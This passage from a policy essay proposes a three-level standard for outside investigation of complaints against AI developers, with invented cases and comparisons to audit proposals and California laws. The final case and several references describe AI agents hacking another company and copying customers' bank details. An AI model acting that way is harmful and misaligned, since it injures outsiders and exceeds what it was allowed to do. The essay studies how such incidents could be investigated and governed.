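At level 1, the checker could read every report, while the public would see only totals and a sample of case histories. At the other two levels, the developer would publish the facts and keep its legal advice separate. People suing the company could still use those facts, so the objection about legal risk is correct on that point, and a company that adopts the standard has to accept that risk.

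A legislature could reduce that legal risk by barring plaintiffs from using an investigation's conclusions as evidence. American law has a rule like this for air accidents. People who sue for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report as evidence, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI would let investigators draw frank conclusions without helping plaintiffs. A serious objection is that it would also take useful evidence away from people the model had harmed.

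The need for secrecy is a stronger objection than legal risk, because a report can reveal how to build a dangerous model or break into a company's systems. Outside investigators can also be hacked. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Investigators can lower the risk by working on the developer's premises and monitored computers, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, so that confidential files stay there.

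If the developer still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors treat the refusal as evidence against the company, which is called an adverse inference. Financial auditors have established practices for clients who withhold records. The inference should depend on how easily the company could have shown the material. An investigator can reasonably suspect the worst of a company that will not produce an ordinary test log, but not of one that refuses to copy a dangerous model onto an outsider's computer.

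The rule on describing redactions rests only on judgment, because nobody has tested whether marking cuts helps readers assess a report. California has adopted a similar rule for organisations that the state will designate to assess AI systems. Under the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may redact their annual reports to the state, but they must describe the nature of each cut, justify it, and keep the original for five years.

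Sometimes even describing what was redacted would do harm. A note that investigators had removed details of a flaw in a named company's software would tell attackers where to look. SB 813 requires a description only as far as the reason for the redaction permits. The objection holds in such cases, but only while the danger lasts. The checker could read the original and set a date to reconsider, such as the day the other company fixes its software.

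### Reopening a case

The evidence for letting an outsider reopen a case comes mainly from Portland's police and, more weakly, from the eight-city study.

The main danger is that a checker will reopen a case over an honest disagreement. If the checker would have delayed a model that the company released, a researcher who had made a defensible decision could face a second investigation. This is the best argument for OpenAI's separate route for safety concerns, and it is convincing for complaints that concern only judgment. In those cases, a reviewer should record what they would have decided and why, without declaring anyone guilty.

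The checker should therefore reopen a case only if the investigator missed important evidence, had an undisclosed tie, or reached a conclusion that the evidence could not support. A disagreement about judgment becomes a possible misconduct case if the people who approved a release never saw a bad test result, because somebody may have kept it from them.

### What a spot check can show

Few complainants will know enough to ask for a reopening, so at level 1 the checker also reinvestigates a random sample of rejected complaints, starting from the original evidence. Suppose again that the developer has rejected 90 complaints, and the checker finds nothing wrong with the 30 drawn at random.

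Finding no errors in the sample would not show that the company had made none. If seven of the 90 rejections (nearly 8%) were wrong, a random draw of 30 would still miss all seven about 5% of the time, and the company would pass.

The team's future performance is slightly more uncertain. A team that wrongly rejects 10% of complaints in the long run has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of making no errors in 30 decisions, so a perfect result is compatible with a true error rate near 10%.

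A larger sample helps a great deal. If the checker reinvestigated 60 of the 90 and found no errors, more than two wrong rejections among the 90 would be unlikely by the same 5% test. If the checker reinvestigated 30 and overturned one, the best estimate would be three wrong rejections in the 90, but there could plausibly be as many as 11.

An error rate of 10% may be tolerable at level 1, where the harm is limited and the company can undo it. It would be far too high for complaints about serious injury, so an outsider sees all the evidence in every case at the higher levels. The sample is limited to 30 because of cost. If each reinvestigation cost $15,000, the sample would cost $450,000, within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate for their most basic kind of audit. A developer with only nine rejected complaints should have the checker reinvestigate them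 all.

### Making management answer

Within 30 days of a report, management would have to either accept each recommendation and give a date for carrying it out, or reject it and explain why. The deadline would be seven days if the finding concerned a danger in a model still in use. The standard would require a response because some police departments have upheld complaints and then done almost nothing. The two deadlines are based only on judgment.

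Outsiders currently have to ask whether a developer followed its own safety advisers' recommendations. In a September 2026 letter, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the agents' breaches, and whether anyone had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. The standard would have required OpenAI to publish the answer to the second question for any recommendation from a level 2 or level 3 investigation.

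A company could meet the deadline by writing that it had carefully considered the recommendation and would keep the matter under review. It could also document its investigator's independence in a long form that nobody reads, and list its redactions too vaguely to be useful. This objection applies to the whole standard and is largely correct. The checker can return after six months to see whether the company has made the changes, and can publish the result, but cannot force a company to change if it is determined not to.

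*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stronger remedy. A government agency would have access to all the information it needed to find an incident's cause, and AI companies would have to make the security and safety changes it recommended. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate, and the Federal Aviation Administration makes the new rules. Separating these roles is an advantage, because an agency that did both might have to investigate whether a change it had ordered caused an accident.

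### A test result left out of a safety report

The engineer's complaint accuses a manager who is not an executive. Nobody has been hurt, and customers use the model for office work they could redo, so the checker confirms level 1. If hospitals used the same model to control equipment, the possible harm would put the complaint at level 2.

The investigator is a compliance officer who does not report to the executive who approved the release. The checker approves a scope that extends from the first test run to the present and covers who saw the result, who removed it and why.

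- **Day 2:** the company acknowledges the letter and copies the test logs, drafts and messages.
- **Day 5:** the checker confirms the level, the scope and the investigator's independence.
- **Day 7:** technical staff decide whether to warn customers, without waiting to learn who was at fault.
- **Day 30:** the investigator finishes a written report.
- **Day 60:** management answers, and corrects the safety report if it has not done so already.

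If the officer finds a message in which the executive told the manager to cut the 12 runs, the complaint moves to level 2. The officer then gives the file to the directors without interviewing the executive.

A more likely failure is that the officer interviews the manager, believes the test was unreliable, and never searches the messages. The checker samples 30 of the 90 rejected complaints, so has only a one in three chance of drawing this one. The engineer could also ask for the complaint to be reopened, but would need to know what the officer had overlooked. The officer should therefore tell the engineer which kinds of records the investigation covered, without revealing what was in them. The engineer could then point out that nobody had looked at the messages.

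### A chief executive said to have misled the board

In another invented case, the chief executive tells the board in March that an outside laboratory has finished reviewing a new model. In June, the head of safety writes to the board that the laboratory stopped halfway, after the company refused to give it more time. The chief executive replies that the laboratory had covered everything important and that "finished" was a fair description.

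The complaint is about an executive, so it belongs at level 2 unless the model could cause a catastrophe. Six of the nine board members attended the March meeting, and they cannot judge the case because their memories of what the chief executive said are evidence. The other three joined later, but the chief executive recruited one of them. That leaves two eligible directors, which is the minimum. If either had a disqualifying tie, the case would go to level 3.

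These two directors choose a law firm that has never worked for the company and agrees not to for the next three years. The company's general counsel reports to the chief executive, so the firm collects the records itself. An outside technical reviewer compares what the laboratory tested with what it had planned to test.

The firm should have copies of the board minutes, recordings and the laboratory's correspondence by day 3. The directors disclose their own ties by day 10 and finish the report by day 75. They then publish the facts. The rest of the board, excluding the chief executive, has until day 105 to respond. In the meantime, the board can pause the release, since it already knows that somebody disputes the review.

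The most likely failure is that the directors ask too narrow a question. They know that if the chief executive leaves, staff may follow and the share price may fall. They could ask whether the chief executive's conduct required removal, find that it did not, and never decide whether the statement in March was true. OpenAI's summary of its review of Altman's dismissal left the same gap. To prevent this, the scope should consist of factual questions: what the chief executive said, what the laboratory had done by then, and what the chief executive knew about it. The board can discuss removal afterwards.

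Even a good report may not settle what "finished" meant. The chief executive might honestly have thought that the remaining tests were unimportant. The directors could find that the evidence does not show a deliberate lie and still conclude that the board approved the release without information it needed. That conclusion would justify a new rule that outside laboratories report directly to the board, whether or not the chief executive stayed.

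### Agents that attacked another company

In the last case, a payroll company discovers that somebody has copied its customers' bank details. It traces the copying to AI agents that a developer was testing, and complains. The complaint goes straight to level 3 because it is about the developer as a whole, and because the harm is serious and has already reached outsiders.

Two outside groups investigate together. One has experience with AI agents, and the other includes former accident investigators and has never evaluated the developer's models. Both should already have a contract with the developer, signed long before the attack, that covers access, payment and publication. OpenAI and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such contract. They agreed on terms eight days after the attack was publicly disclosed, when OpenAI had far more bargaining power than it would have had a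 year earlier.

In the first hours, the developer stops the agents, warns the payroll company, and copies its own logs and models. The investigators can read the logs by day 2. They publish the basic facts by day 45 and a full account of the causes within six months, and management has 30 days to answer each report.

The first of these deadlines is realistic. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Thirty-six days later, on 26 August, it published its own 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The six-month limit allows time for the wider questions that Wijk and colleagues had to leave out.

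The investigators may well describe the attack accurately but only guess at its cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still nascent in AI safety and notes that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. Investigators can use the logs to work out which agent used which password. To learn why the agents were willing to steal, investigators may have to rerun the model under different conditions and search its training data, and even then several explanations may fit.

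Investigators may also lose access to staff in ways the contract cannot prevent. Breaking into a computer system can be a crime, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Staff who might face prosecution could refuse interviews on their lawyers' advice. The investigators would then have to rely on messages and logs, and might never learn what an engineer thought an early warning meant. They should still publish the basic facts on time and list who refused to speak, by role if not by name.

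### How published proposals compare

Most published proposals concern routine audits or major incidents, so few would deal with a complaint like the engineer's. Brundage and colleagues come closest, proposing regular audits of a developer's whole organisation at four levels of assurance, with extra reviews after serious incidents. An audit at the lowest level, which they recommend for frontier AI in general, takes a few weeks. The auditors mostly accept what the company tells them and cannot detect deliberate concealment, so they would probably miss the 12 bad runs.

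Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon. At that level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and can detect when a company has reported only its favourable results. Such an audit might cost $1 million or more. It could find the missing runs before anybody complained, which a complaint system cannot do. In that respect, they ask for much more than the three-level standard requires.

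They ask for less in other ways. They require payment to come from somebody other than the audited company only at their third level, which they consider at least very difficult today. They would give the board and executives the full report and the public a summary or redacted version. They also focus more on whether a company's systems and practices are sound than on whether a particular manager lied. A developer could sensibly have both the audits and the standard, and give its auditors the list of complaints so they know where to look.

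METR's proposal for investigating misbehaving agents goes further than the standard on technical causes, because it would ideally include retraining a model without parts of its data. The standard would not require this retraining, which could cost more than the rest of the investigation. But METR concentrates on the agents' motives, while investigators under the standard would also ask what managers knew. According to The Decoder, METR would also accept a company's own investigation if independent researchers reviewed it in depth. That would not be enough at level 3 of the standard, because the company would choose which evidence to collect about itself.

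California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and both require less than the proposed standard. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January and is voluntary, according to Sen. McNerney's office. The state has until 2028 to set criteria for the organisations it will designate. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and they may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards would be relevant but not conclusive.

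The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bans unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends. The three-year ban on further work for the law firm in the chief executive's case is much stricter, though it might put off good candidates. The two laws could still help a developer that adopted the standard, since they will produce lists from which someone could choose an outside checker.

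The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, asks for less than either law. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes assessments in which internal teams do the main work and outsiders confirm or supplement it "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide whether to involve outsiders.

In July 2026, six House members from both parties proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, on Rep. Lieu's office's website. These audits would cover security, so they might not extend to a misleading safety report or a false statement to the board.

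The federal investigator Arnold and Llerena propose would have the legal power that a voluntary standard lacks, and could bring in groups such as METR. It would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, so the engineer and the head of safety would still depend on the company's own process. But it would be better than level 3 for the attack on the payroll company.

At level 3, a developer that broke its contract by refusing to open its files might have to pay damages, and investigators could publish the refusal, but a court might take months to order the company to comply. One commenter on the report by Wijk and colleagues suggested a law requiring companies to submit to outside investigation once an incident passed a set severity. Without such a law, the developer can still decide that breaking its promise would hurt it less than keeping it.
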